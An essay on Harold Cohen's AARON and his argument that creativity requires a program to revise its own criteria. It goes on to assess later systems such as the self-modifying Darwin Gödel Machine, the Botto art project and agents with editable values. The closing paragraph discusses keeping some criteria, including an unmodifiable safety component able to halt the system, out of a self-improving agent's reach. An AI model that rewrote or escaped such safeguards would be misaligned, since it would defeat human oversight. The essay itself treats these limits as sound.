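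Cohen did not claim that creative programs were impossible. The journal *Leonardo* lists an article of his under the same title from February 2002, with a subtitle that includes "the Possibility of Creative Computer Programs". The last two parts of his 1981 RAND paper develop a model of creativity based on how memory associates one thing with another, then set out broad specifications for a program that would behave creatively. But nearly twenty years later, AARON still carried nothing over from one drawing to the next.

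### Rules and the reasons behind them

In Right Click Save, Paul Cohen quotes the central passage of his father's 1999 paper. Harold Cohen argued that anyone writing a creative program has to separate a rule from "what implicitly informs the rule", or a predicate from a criterion. A predicate is a true-or-false test, such as whether the last figure was open, and a criterion is a standard that explains why the test is worth making.

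AARON's 1979 rule for balancing open and closed figures illustrates the difference. The program could check whether the last figure was open and how many open figures were on the sheet. The criterion behind the rule was Cohen's preference for a mixture, which appeared nowhere in the code.

Cohen could have given the program a standard for judging its own rules. For example, he could have instructed it to keep between 40% and 60% of its figures closed and allowed it to rewrite its other rules to achieve this. But somebody could still ask why the range should be 40% to 60%. Cohen's answer would have drawn on his belief that closed forms seem to refer to objects while open lines connect them. If he had added that belief to the program as well, the next question would have been why a drawing should seem to refer to anything. A statement can therefore be a criterion for judging other rules and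 still look arbitrary until someone gives the reason for it.

Cohen returned to the subject in *Decoupling Art and Affluence*, a talk he gave to a conference of Lisp users in Seattle in 2001. Lisp, which AARON was running in by then, stores programs in the same kind of lists as other data. This makes it fairly easy for one program to build or alter another, so self-modifying code would hardly have impressed this audience. Cohen was asking where a program would get a reason to alter itself, a question that a better programming language could not settle.

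### Four ways a program could change

People use "self-modification" for several processes that have little in common. The invented colour rule from AARON's early colouring helps tell them apart. It required touching shapes to differ in brightness by at least 2 on a scale of 10, so every edge was clear.

| What the program changes | Example | What makes the change an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, at random | The minimum difference goes from 2 to 3.1 | Nothing |
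| Settings, to raise a score | It tries several minimums and keeps the one that viewers rate highest | The viewers' ratings |
| Its code | It drops the rule and separates shapes with a thin pale gap instead | The same ratings, or a test for clear edges |
| Its criteria | It stops caring about clear edges and lets people merge into the garden behind them | A new idea of what the picture is for |

AARON already made random choices within limits. Changing those limits at random would have given it more variety but no direction. Cohen valued the surprises that chance produced, as he explained in a 2013 email to Sundararajan, but he himself had to recognise a surprise as a clue about what to try next. Similarly, in evolutionary art, a program generates variations and something else determines which ones survive.

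A program can use a score to select changes that improve its work, rather than changing at random. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had improved this way, and Cohen had wondered in 1974 whether a drawing program could do the same. He explained part of his doubt in a 2001 talk. "AARON's work is intended for human use", he said, so its criteria had to reflect what people respond to in an image. No formula measures that as exactly as a win measures success at checkers. Viewers could rate the pictures instead, but a program that learned from their ratings would only get better at what they already liked. If they preferred athletes to abstract shapes, it would learn to draw more appealing athletes, but the ratings would not lead it to reconsider whether to draw athletes at all.

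Replacing AARON's rules with a neural network would not answer this objection. A network trained on rated pictures might learn distinctions that Cohen could never have put into words, but the ratings would still define success. Paul Cohen argues that his father's argument does not depend on whether a program is a production system or a neural network.

A program that rewrites its own code might replace every line it started with and still be working to its original standard. The program in the table that invents a pale gap has found a method Cohen might never have thought of, but it gives clear edges exactly as much weight as before.

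Artists' goals sometimes change, as Cohen's did when he removed AARON's black outlines. Removing them made neighbouring shapes easier to confuse, so a program that judged its changes by the clarity of edges would have rejected the idea after one try. Cohen accepted the loss of clarity because he now wanted the colours to define the shapes, and by that new standard the pictures had improved.

Cohen needed to explain where a change of criterion comes from, because a program could easily meet the wording of the 1999 condition in a trivial way, such as by picking a new criterion from a list every week. There would be no more reason to use this week's criterion than last week's, so the changes would have nothing to do with an artist's development.

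### The chain of criteria

Cohen's explanation in 2001 was that criteria form a chain. Judgements about a single work, such as whether a blue is too dark, are at the lower end and depend on more general standards. Those standards depend on what the artist believes about pictures and people, and on a long history of making and looking at art.

Roughly speaking, Cohen removed the outlines because he thought colour should organise a picture. That view came from his beliefs about how viewers look at shapes, which in turn came from his absorption in colour as a painter in the 1960s, before he had a computer. AARON received only the resulting code, which coloured the shapes and left out the lines, so it had no way to determine when to put the lines back.

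Cohen asked whether a program could ever contain "enough of that chain of criteria" to direct its own development, as people expect artists to do. He contrasted this with the easier question of whether a program can modify itself to satisfy criteria it already has. By asking for "enough," he did not require a program to supply every reason it acts on, although he never indicated how much of the chain it would need.

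AARON's history gave Cohen a good deal of evidence that the upper part of the chain was outside the program. Many of its changes of direction came when its output was not failing. In 1979 he lost interest in the drawings just as demand for them was growing. By 1986 AARON was drawing recognisable people in gardens, and he decided that a program clever enough to do that should also do its own colouring. A program designed to detect and repair failures would have found nothing to repair on either occasion.

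Other changes did begin with failures. AARON got its floor plan because the people it drew were standing on one another's feet, and its three-dimensional figures because the flat ones could not hold an arm across the body. In 2006 the colouring rules still produced good pictures, but they had become so tangled that changing one often broke another. A program could in principle detect all of these problems, and the last is the easiest to detect because the program only has to count how often a change causes an error. Cohen's argument requires only that some important changes come from a new view of art, and the move to colour seems a fair example.

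Boredom is a harder case for Cohen's argument. In 1979 he wanted more originality from the program than its structure allowed. A program that kept a record of its drawings could compare new ones with old ones and alter its rules when they became too similar. It might well have abandoned the 1979 style without anyone's help, but it would have had no particular reason to turn to children's scribbling, which Cohen chose because he thought it might show how marks first come to stand for things.

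Whether something is a fault or a decision also depends on reasons outside the code. Suppose a bug causes AARON to draw a face without a nose. The program has a list of the parts of a face, so it could detect the omission and add the nose. That would be the right repair for a portrait of Jerome Rothenberg. But Cohen had started AARON to find out how little a set of marks needs to work as an image, and he knew that people see faces in closed outlines with a few marks inside. An artist with that interest might keep the noseless face and remove the nose from the list. The picture and the list are the same in both cases, so to choose between adding the nose and changing the list, the program would need some idea of why it was drawing faces.

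Some of Cohen's reasons were about the price and ownership of art rather than how pictures look. He sold a thousand original drawings from the Tate Gallery exhibition for twenty-five dollars each, and the title of his 2001 talk suggests that separating art from wealth mattered to him. By then AARON's output was also becoming available outside galleries, and the magazine *Flash Art* describes the program as developing from drawing and painting to an online platform for mass printing. Wanting many people to own original art is a reason to value a program that works quickly and never repeats itself. But even a thorough analysis of the drawings would not show what they should cost or who should have them.

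### The worldview claim and its date

An artist's view of what the world is like and what matters in it is at the top of the chain. In a 1976 paper, Cohen had made the development of this view the basis of art and objected that AARON only made legal moves in a fixed game. He already used the term "world model" there, comparing the program's basic concepts, such as closure, to parts of a person's world model.

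Cohen stated this view most directly on American public radio. Studio 360's *Robopainter* (2012) quotes him as saying that creativity "has to involve self-modification in the sense that" a creative act must leave its maker with "a different world model than it had before". The web page is dated 2 July 2012, but a note on it says the item was first broadcast on 16 December 2011. The World (2013) carried the same item on 15 August 2013. The remark therefore dates from the period when Cohen had just begun to call AARON his collaborator.

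When Studio 360's *Robopainter* (2015) repeated the item that November, an editor had cut "in the sense that" and split the sentence in two. The shorter version can be read as setting two requirements, self-modification and a changed world model. The earlier version sets only one, because its second half defines the kind of self-modification Cohen meant. On that reading, a program that rewrites its code but ends up with the same view of the world has not modified itself in the relevant sense. The earlier wording also refers to the creator as "it", which leaves room for a creator that isn't a person.

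The 2001 talk described a chain of criteria running from an artist's beliefs down to single works, and the 2011 radio statement added that the work changes those beliefs. Together they form a loop in which beliefs about the world give the artist criteria, the criteria guide the work, and the finished work changes the beliefs. Cohen had described a similar loop in 1974, in which artists use art to modify themselves. A program with fixed beliefs could not modify itself this way, however many works it made.

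Cohen had a fairly concrete idea of how the return half of the loop works in people. He thought the drawing students he had timed with a stopwatch worked mainly from internal models and glanced at the sitter "to confirm or revise" them. He added that a drawing, once it exists, is an object in its own right, so its maker has to respond to its logic as well as to the subject. Either the sitter or the drawing can therefore surprise a student.

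From the 1980s onward, AARON had a table of typical body dimensions, but it received no input from real bodies that might have shown the table to be wrong. *Flash Art* makes a similar point about the whole project. People develop their ways of understanding by testing them against the real world, and AARON had no external world to test anything against.

Cohen's worldview condition requires a change in the concepts a maker uses to describe the world, though the radio statement doesn't make this explicit. AARON's model of its world changed constantly, but only in a narrower sense. In 1976 Cohen called the developing drawing "the world of the program", and the program updated its record of that world with every line. If such updates were enough, AARON would have met the condition from the beginning, but they concerned only what was on the sheet. AARON could register that a new closed form occupied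 certain cells, but it could not stop treating closure as important.

Read strictly, the statement also sets a very high standard for creativity. A portrait painter may produce a good likeness without seeing the world any differently afterward. Either most artists are rarely creative, or small changes in outlook must count, which would require a minimum that Cohen did not specify.

### Why AARON could not learn from its pictures

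For AARON to modify itself, its finished pictures would have had to affect its rules. Cohen thought seriously about how this might work and found several obstacles, all more practical than his argument about criteria.

AARON kept no record of its drawings, so it could not learn from them or detect when a new one resembled an earlier one. This was probably the easiest problem to solve. By 2007 AARON was making a hundred pictures a night, and storing them would have been simple enough.

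A store of image files would not have helped much, though, because AARON had only the numbers behind its pictures and no useful description of them. According to Paul Cohen, machine learning at the time needed data in which someone had already identified the relevant features of each example, such as colour and diameter for a program that sorts fruit. Harold Cohen could not name the features that made him prefer one AARON picture to another. Even with a description that matched what he saw, he would have had to correlate the program's variables with his own assessments of the results, and in 2006 he asked whether that was possible.

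His 2013 email suggests why it would have been difficult. He sometimes picked an image because it was an unusually clear example of what he thought he was doing and sometimes because it was the exact opposite, so the same feature could lead him to keep one picture and reject another. Much of the time he did not bother to work out why he preferred one image, just as he might not bother to explain why he preferred one Cézanne to another.

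Even with a perfect description, AARON would have faced the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which of many decisions is responsible for a result. In the colour script of 2006, the program picked a code, a lightness and a saturation for each leaf, so a tree with 200 leaves took 600 random choices. If Cohen had given the picture six out of ten, AARON would have had to divide that one score among all 600, as well as its decisions about shape and position. With enough rated pictures, it might have found that certain choices tended to go with higher scores. But a pale leaf can work well beside a dark one and not beside another pale one, so the value of a choice depends on hundreds of others.

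Cohen could have rated enough pictures to train AARON, but his standard was changing. At one minute per picture, he could have rated a night's work in under two hours, and ten thousand pictures in a hundred days. But he tended to choose images that pointed to what he wanted to do next, so ratings collected in 2007 would have taught AARON what he wanted to do next in 2007. By the time the program had learned this, he might have already done it and become bored with it.

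Better memory, better descriptions and a solution to credit assignment would help AARON satisfy a standard more efficiently, but someone or something would still have to revise the standard. Paul Cohen thinks that programs can probably now "learn to do better" at art because of later methods, but he agrees with his father that this alone would not make them creative.

### Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Boden

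Some eminent people disagreed with Cohen about AARON. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of artificial intelligence at Stanford when Cohen worked there, told Studio 360 that a creative act is "actually a behavior that you observe". He said it produces an emotion in observers, who wonder how he, she or it thought of that. AARON had been causing this reaction since Kassel, sometimes in Cohen himself.

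Feigenbaum's test has the advantage of applying equally to people and machines. We judge whether a painting is creative by looking at it, without inspecting the painter's world model. Cohen's test requires knowledge of the maker that viewers almost never have, as he pointed out in 1976 when he warned against inferring an artist's behaviour from finished objects.

But wonder depends heavily on ignorance. A visitor who asks how AARON thought of something may stop asking after reading the relevant rule, although the drawing has not changed. In a 1995 passage quoted by Sundararajan, Cohen wrote that it is equally easy to assert that machines think and that they don't, and that both assertions are fruitless if you do not know exactly what the machine did. This is also a good reply to Feigenbaum, because wonder is evidence that something interesting happened, but one still has to find out what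 it was.

On the radio, Cohen answered that AARON was highly intelligent but that "having a brain and having a life are two different things". He presumably meant that a life is what gives an artist a world model to change. The remark does little to support the argument because it leaves open which parts of a life are necessary. A program would not need a childhood if it could get what artists take from childhood in some other way.

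Bruce Buchanan, another artificial intelligence researcher, took a position between the two. In a presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, he called AARON a "much more talented and creative artist" than most people would claim to be. According to Sundararajan, he also explained why it fell short of Cohen's standard. AARON would never choose to break its rules, would not reflect on them as something it might want to change, and had no sense of experience from one drawing to the next. The failure to reflect is the most serious of these. Cohen could have added a few lines of code to make AARON break a rule in one drawing out of twenty, and an archive would have given it some continuity, but neither change would have given it a reason to prefer the drawing that broke the rule.

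Boden bases her case on a broader definition of creativity, which she describes in *Creativity in a Nutshell* as a capacity to produce ideas or objects that are "new, surprising, and valuable". She holds that "every one of us is creative, to a degree", not just a tiny elite. AARON's pictures were new, they surprised even Cohen, and people exhibited and bought them. Boden also counts new work within an existing style as creative, so AARON doesn't have to invent a new style to qualify.

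She regards AARON as the leading example in the visual arts of generative art that a computer makes by itself, because its programmer "tweaks no knobs while it is running". This was already true in 1976, when Cohen wrote that there was no way to interfere with a drawing in progress and no convenient way to change the program's settings beforehand. Cohen's argument, however, is about the time between runs, when he altered the program and the criteria changed.

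In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), written for the National Humanities Center, Boden separated understanding human creativity from producing machine creativity, in which a computer at least appears to be creative to some degree. She was more interested in the first. Her account of human creativity also unexpectedly supports Cohen on one point. She holds that human creativity grows out of ordinary abilities, including perception, memory and reflective self-criticism. AARON could not perceive anything outside the program, remember its work or criticise it. Its pictures meet Boden's definition, but the process behind them lacked much of what she thinks makes people creative.

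Cohen disliked the vocabulary of creativity, and in a 1999 article he called "creative" a word he did his "very best never to use". But he accepted part of the case against him. In 2009 he was prepared to call AARON creative in colour and form, and in 2010 he offered his dialogue with the program as an example of machine creativity, "albeit a small one". In effect, he granted AARON the everyday, small-c creativity that psychologists sometimes distinguish from the big-C kind that changes a field.

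Cohen was talking here about the dialogue between himself and AARON, while his flat denial on the radio a year later was about the program alone. AARON's pictures changed how he saw the world, so the pair met his 2011 condition even though the program by itself did not. He remained strict about programs by themselves. In the last months of Cohen's life, Pindar Van Arman, an artist who builds painting robots, asked him for advice on a talk about artificial creativity, and Cohen told him that Van Arman might be exaggerating what his robot could do (Van Arman 2016).

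Cohen thought AARON fell short because of something it did not do, and he could describe what a program would need to do. He therefore differed from another kind of sceptic Boden describes, who thinks that no computer could "really" be creative even if its performance matched the best human work.

### How much one program's history can prove

Cohen made every change to AARON's criteria himself. This is his main evidence that the reasons for those changes came from outside the program. It is good evidence about AARON, but it cannot show that such reasons must always come from outside a program, because he never built a version designed to revise its own criteria.

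Paul Cohen has found no explicit statement in his father's writing that he wanted AARON to be creative, and thinks his father neither tackled these problems nor seemed to want to. The 1981 design specifications show that the idea once interested him. But he reacted badly when AARON took over more of the drawing in 2009, and a program that changed its own criteria would have left him with even less to do.

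To his credit, Cohen put the strongest version of his argument as a question when he asked in 2001 whether enough of the chain could ever be inside a program. His actual claim, that a program's creativity is ultimately limited by its ability to modify its criteria, is conditional. Programmers can use it to decide what to work on, and AARON's history reasonably supports this more limited claim.

A larger difficulty is that human criteria also come partly from outside, as Cohen repeatedly said. "Nobody really invents art from scratch", he told Studio 360, and he thought the vast majority of artists follow rules they were taught growing up or at art school. In 1976 he wrote that culture shapes all our behaviour to some degree. His example was the European tradition of realistic drawing, in which students had to spend at least three years persuading their eyes to see what they were supposed to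 see. He also denied that artists have special mental equipment, or any "hot-line to the infinite".

Criteria are most plausibly "internal" if the maker holds them, acts on them and can revise them in light of what happens. If the maker also had to invent them, hardly any artist would be creative. The criteria of Cohen's drawing students were internal in this sense. The students became interested in crowded junctions because their teacher had pointed them out, but then worked out their own rules for using them. On this reading, a program's criteria can be internal even if a programmer supplied the first ones, depending on what happens to them afterwards.

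The idea of a chain also makes artistic decisions look more orderly than they often are. Cohen's return to oil paint in 2010, one of the biggest changes of his career, began when a grey background annoyed him and he painted over it. He later concluded that he had been trying to make viewers believe someone had meant the image, although he had not known this at the time. This may have been his reason all along, or he may have constructed it after he saw that the painting looked better. Either way, he changed direction without consulting a criterion he could have stated.

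This episode complicates the distinction between rules and criteria. If Cohen could not state his own criterion until after he had acted on it, a program might also acquire a new criterion before anyone could find it in the code. The episode fits the radio statement much better, because painting changed his view of what pictures need. It suggests that a critic should look for a lasting change in how a program chooses and judges its work, and worry less about whether stated reasons came first.

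Cohen's mistake about colour is another reason for caution. In his 2007 essay, he admitted that he had been "focusing on the wrong problem" when he assumed that AARON would have to colour pictures as people do.

He may have made the same mistake about self-modification. The standard he set in 2001 was the development we expect of human artists, including a long personal history and a view of the world, though he had said in 1995 that he wanted AARON's work to look less human. A program might revise its criteria for a good picture by a process no painter would recognise, just as the colour script chose colours in a way no painter could.

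## Whether later AI systems meet Cohen's condition

In a 2026 essay for Right Click Save, Paul Cohen asked whether fifty years of progress had changed his father's answer about creative programs. The essay is undated, but his *The Trouble with Terminology* (30 March 2026) lists it as part of the same series. It was out by 31 March, when Gazelli Art House's notice *Right Click Save* (2026) mentioned all three essays in the series.

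He thinks most of the technical obstacles have eased. Deep learning finds useful features in raw images, so nobody has to name them in advance. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by trial and error to increase a reward, can identify which of many choices led to a good result. Programs also now write and test other programs so quickly that he thinks they could probably trace what causes effects such as AARON's "personality".

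Reinforcement learning still needs a reward, though, and somebody has to decide what earns it. Paul Cohen concludes that, as far as he knows, nobody has built a program that is creative in his father's sense, because people still guide art programs "by programming or prompting or voting for images". He wouldn't bet against such a program in future. He names no later systems, so his conclusion needs checking against some. Two good candidates are a program that rewrites its own code and a project that has been selling machine-made art since 2021.

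### A program that rewrites its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that breeds coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model, which is a neural network trained on text, and some code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model itself never changes. An agent can rewrite only the code around it, which includes its tools and working methods. The system repeats these steps:

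1. It picks a parent from an archive, which starts with a single agent. High scorers have better odds, as do agents with few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
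5. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software projects. The first agent had solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Picking the best of 80 agents slightly overstates the winner's ability, since each score involves some luck. But the winner on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development. With a newer language model, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. The gains came from practical changes, such as viewing part of a file instead of the whole, or trying a task several times and having a model choose the best attempt.

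The archive helped the system improve. Agents from rounds 4 and 56 scored worse than their parents but had descendants that outscored every earlier agent. When the system always built on the latest version instead, one bad change made later progress harder.

A program that scored pictures on clear edges could have used an archive to keep a version of AARON without black outlines and try to build on it. But the program would still have counted only a descendant with clear edges as a success, because an archive doesn't change how a program scores pictures.

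In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set the tests, the rules for the archive and the method of choosing parents, and the system cannot alter any of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could develop its tasks alongside its agents, so that improvement would no longer depend on a single objective. *Hyperagents* (2026) instead puts the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the modifications into one editable program, so the method of self-improvement can itself improve. The program still needs a criterion for what counts as an improvement.

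### How Botto makes and chooses pictures

Botto is an art project based on an idea by the German artist Mario Klingemann. Its software generates images, and members of an online community called BottoDAO vote on which ones to sell. In *This artist has made millions of dollars. And it's not even human*, CNN's Chung and Holland reported that Botto's sales had passed $6 million by March 2026 and that the project had about 5,000 active participants.

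Each week, according to Botto's documentation, an algorithm combines random words and phrases into prompts, and image generators turn these into as many as 70,000 pictures. A "taste model" trained on past votes picks 350 of them to join 700 left over from earlier weeks. The community votes, the winner goes to auction, and the 349 pictures with the lowest scores drop out. The new votes are then used to adjust the taste model and steer the prompts towards features that people liked. To limit the power of big investors, 500 votes from separate people count for more in training than 2,000 votes from one person.

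At full output, the community sees one of every 200 new pictures. Yu and Wohl (2026), in *Who Chooses the Artwork?*, call agency in Botto "distributed but asymmetrical" because the voters influence the software but the software controls what they can vote on. Their analysis relies on the project's own documentation, and outsiders cannot inspect the weekly votes, so most claims about how Botto works depend on information from the people who run it.

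Botto's *Creative Reasoning* describes a slower method that the project added in July 2025. Each session starts with a hypothesis, which can come from research on the current theme, three random art trends, a few random words, or a question about Botto itself, such as "What does my uncertainty look like?" The software makes an image and scores it on qualities including composition, emotion, "populist appeal" and "meme potential". It also compares the image with similar ones that people have voted on. Then it revises the prompt and tries again until the result is good enough, typically with a limit of ten images. A second loop reviews whole sessions and changes the instructions for later ones.

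The software logs every session in a database called the knowledge graph, which also covers Botto's past works, votes, exhibitions and artistic philosophy. AARON never had a memory of this kind. Botto's page on the database describes owning one's "history, values, and worldview" as a core condition of autonomy, which is close to Cohen's view. But people built the database, and selected members of the community have been checking it for accuracy.

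Botto can also choose among its own pictures, an ability that was still on Cohen's "can't-do-that" list in 2007. Since early 2024, the taste model has chosen the thirteenth and last work of each period, without a community vote. It searches the millions of images Botto has made for the one most strongly related to the other twelve works. Yu and Wohl point out that the project has not fully disclosed how the scoring works.

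This is a real selection with no person involved, but people's preferences still define it. The taste model learned from their votes, and they voted for the other twelve works. The method also favours a picture that fits in, so it would tend to miss the exact opposites that Cohen sometimes chose.

### New themes and new reasons

Each period lasts about three months and usually has a theme. Botto's software used to propose a list of themes for the community to vote on. In January 2026 the software chose the theme itself for the first time, picking "Collapse Aesthetics", about the beauty that appears when a system breaks down. It now generates a few candidates, criticises and ranks them, and publishes an explanation of its choice. The community can overrule the choice if dissent is overwhelming, and the core team can overrule it if the theme threatens Botto's brand.

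This is the best evidence against Paul Cohen's summary, because nobody programmed, prompted or voted for that particular theme. Botto's *PERIOD #14* quotes the software's explanation: the theme had scored highest on the evaluation criteria, "but more importantly, it's the theme I can defend most passionately". According to the explanation, the theme was also sophisticated enough for "institutional contexts". By Paul Cohen's standard of observable behaviour, the program ranked some themes and wrote a defence of the winner. The word "passionately" adds nothing to that description unless the claimed passion made some difference to the software's behaviour.

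A new theme changes what the pictures are about, and a new image generator changes how they look, but neither has to involve a new reason for making pictures. In 2025, for example, Botto dropped two image generators, Flux and Kandinsky, when each fell below 5% of the pool. This changed the mix of styles, but the reason was still popularity.

*Recursivism* (2026) proposes two measures of how self-transforming art changes, but neither separates style from reasons. One is memory, roughly the similarity between one output and the next:

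μ ≈ sim(Oₙ, Oₙ₊₁)

The other is evolvability, the change in the rule that generates the outputs:

ρ ≈ Δ ruleₙ

AARON in the 1970s would score high on the first measure because its drawings strongly resembled one another, although it kept no record of them. The Darwin Gödel Machine would score high on the second, although the tests it worked towards never changed.

A changed reason should continue to affect what a program accepts and rejects after the occasion for the change has passed. If Botto's software spent three months making pictures about breakdown and then began to mark down tidy compositions, even when they suited the next theme and voters liked them, that would suggest a new standard. The project could test for this by having the software rank the same thousand old images before and after a period, without giving it the theme. Botto has more than seven million unseen images it could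 use. If the ranking changed in a way that recent votes did not explain, the software would have acquired a preference of its own.

The next theme, from April to July 2026, was "False Symmetries", about patterns that are almost symmetrical. Botto's *PERIOD #15* quotes the software's explanation that such a flaw is "not failure — it's a choice". Both themes are about order that gives way. Botto's *Periods* lists similar themes from the years when the community had the final choice, including Paradox in 2023, Interstice in 2024 and Liminal Thresholds in 2025. Two themes are too few to tell whether the resemblance is a sign of a developing interest or comes from Botto's memory of its own history, the voters' taste, or the kinds of subject that language models tend to suggest.

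### Agents that can edit their own values

Some recent experiments aim more directly at changing what an agent cares about. In *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation of several interacting agents, each agent starts with a profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. Each profile has two copies, one fixed and one that the agent can edit. The agent records events in its memory and rates their importance from 1 to 10. When the ratings of new memories reach a set total, the language model reviews both copies and some of the most important memories, then decides whether to revise the editable copy. Both copies are included in the prompt for the agent's later decisions.

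A painting agent built this way might have "clear edges" among its values and a review threshold of 25. If it recorded a viewer's complaint that the outlines distract from the colours, rated 9, and two pictures in which colour alone separated the shapes, rated 8 each, the ratings would total 25 and trigger a review. The agent might then replace "clear edges" with "colour organises the picture" and stop drawing outlines. It would have changed a criterion because of its own experience, which is very nearly what Cohen asked for in 1999.

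The agents in *Artism* (2025) are simulated artists, unlike those in MicroVerse. Each one observes the others' works and statements, retrieves relevant memories and updates a description of its artistic views. It then decides whether to make a new work, comment on someone else's or publish an opinion. Its reasons can include gaining professional influence, joining a controversy or keeping its style consistent. An agent's private description of its views can differ from what it publishes, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on Botto's published explanations.

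An agent can rewrite its profile without changing its work, so a revised list of values is weak evidence by itself. The language model's standard for a good reason to revise also comes from its training. This does not rule such agents out, since artists' reasons also come partly from outside, but it does mean an experiment should compare agents with the same model but different experiences. If they all ended up with much the same values, the model would explain the result better than their experiences would.

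Time is another difficulty. Paul Cohen says in Right Click Save that his father imagined an artist's criteria changing slowly, with a long history of earlier changes behind them. *Sophia* (2025) describes an agent that generates its own learning goals, but the demonstration lasted 24 hours. Botto has existed for several years, although it has had long-term memory only since 2025.

### How much of the condition these systems meet

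| System | What it can change | What people fixed | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AARON | Nothing between drawings | All its rules | Cohen's judgement |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools and working methods | The language model, the tests and the archive rules | Solving programming tasks |
| Botto | Prompts, taste model, session instructions and themes | The overall process and the power to overrule themes | Votes and a list of qualities |
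| *MicroVerse* agents | Their stated values, personality and goals | The initial profile and the timing of reviews | For revisions, whatever the language model decides |

Among the art systems, Botto has the best claim to partly meeting the condition. It keeps a record of its work, uses past sessions to change its instructions, and gives reasons for its choice of subject. Unlike AARON, it has also had some contact with the outside world. At the Art Basel fair in Hong Kong in March 2026, it used two cameras to observe visitors and selected one every two or three minutes. It interpreted that person's expression, used the interpretation to create a character to deliberate with, and changed a picture on a large screen in response. Chung and Holland report that the data will also influence its later work.

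Botto's dependence on votes does not by itself disqualify it, because a standard can come from other people as long as its new holder can revise it. Botto falls short on revision, because more votes make its taste model better at predicting the community but give it no way to conclude that the voters are wrong. The software includes some unusual pictures to keep its taste from narrowing too quickly, but people instructed it to do that. Botto's *Artistic Direction* more or less acknowledges this limit, describing learning to "say no", and explaining why in terms of a larger vision, as an important sign of maturity still to come. People also made the project's biggest changes, including adding the memory and the right to choose themes, much as Cohen had made AARON's.

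Two other papers are sceptical about current systems in general. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) accepts that self-improving agents challenge older ideas of creativity but denies that they are enough to establish genuine creativity. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) says that existing agents work towards externally defined objectives. That is true of the Darwin Gödel Machine and mostly true of Botto, but less true of MicroVerse, whose agents can rewrite their goals. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) reserves its highest level of creative autonomy for a system that invents new creative paradigms and "modifies its own aesthetic values". Like Cohen, it ranks changing one's own values above independently conceiving, making and publishing original work.

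Paul Cohen's main conclusion therefore still holds for these systems, since none has shown a developing view of the world that redirects a body of art over several years. But his description of how people guide art programs needed qualifying even when he published it, because Botto had chosen a theme two months earlier. Most of the necessary parts now exist separately: Botto has the long record of work, MicroVerse has the editable values, and the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its own methods. Somebody could probably combine them, but it is much less certain that the resulting changes would amount to artistic development.

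People also have reasons to keep some criteria out of a program's reach. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* warns that an agent that sets its own goals and rewards may drift too far to be a useful creative tool. Zhang and colleagues raise the idea of a safety component that the system cannot modify, which would evaluate the rest of the system and could halt it. Such limits are compatible with Cohen's condition, because he asked only whether "enough" of the chain of criteria could be inside a program. For example, a painting program with a fixed rule against causing harm could still revise its own criteria for outlines.
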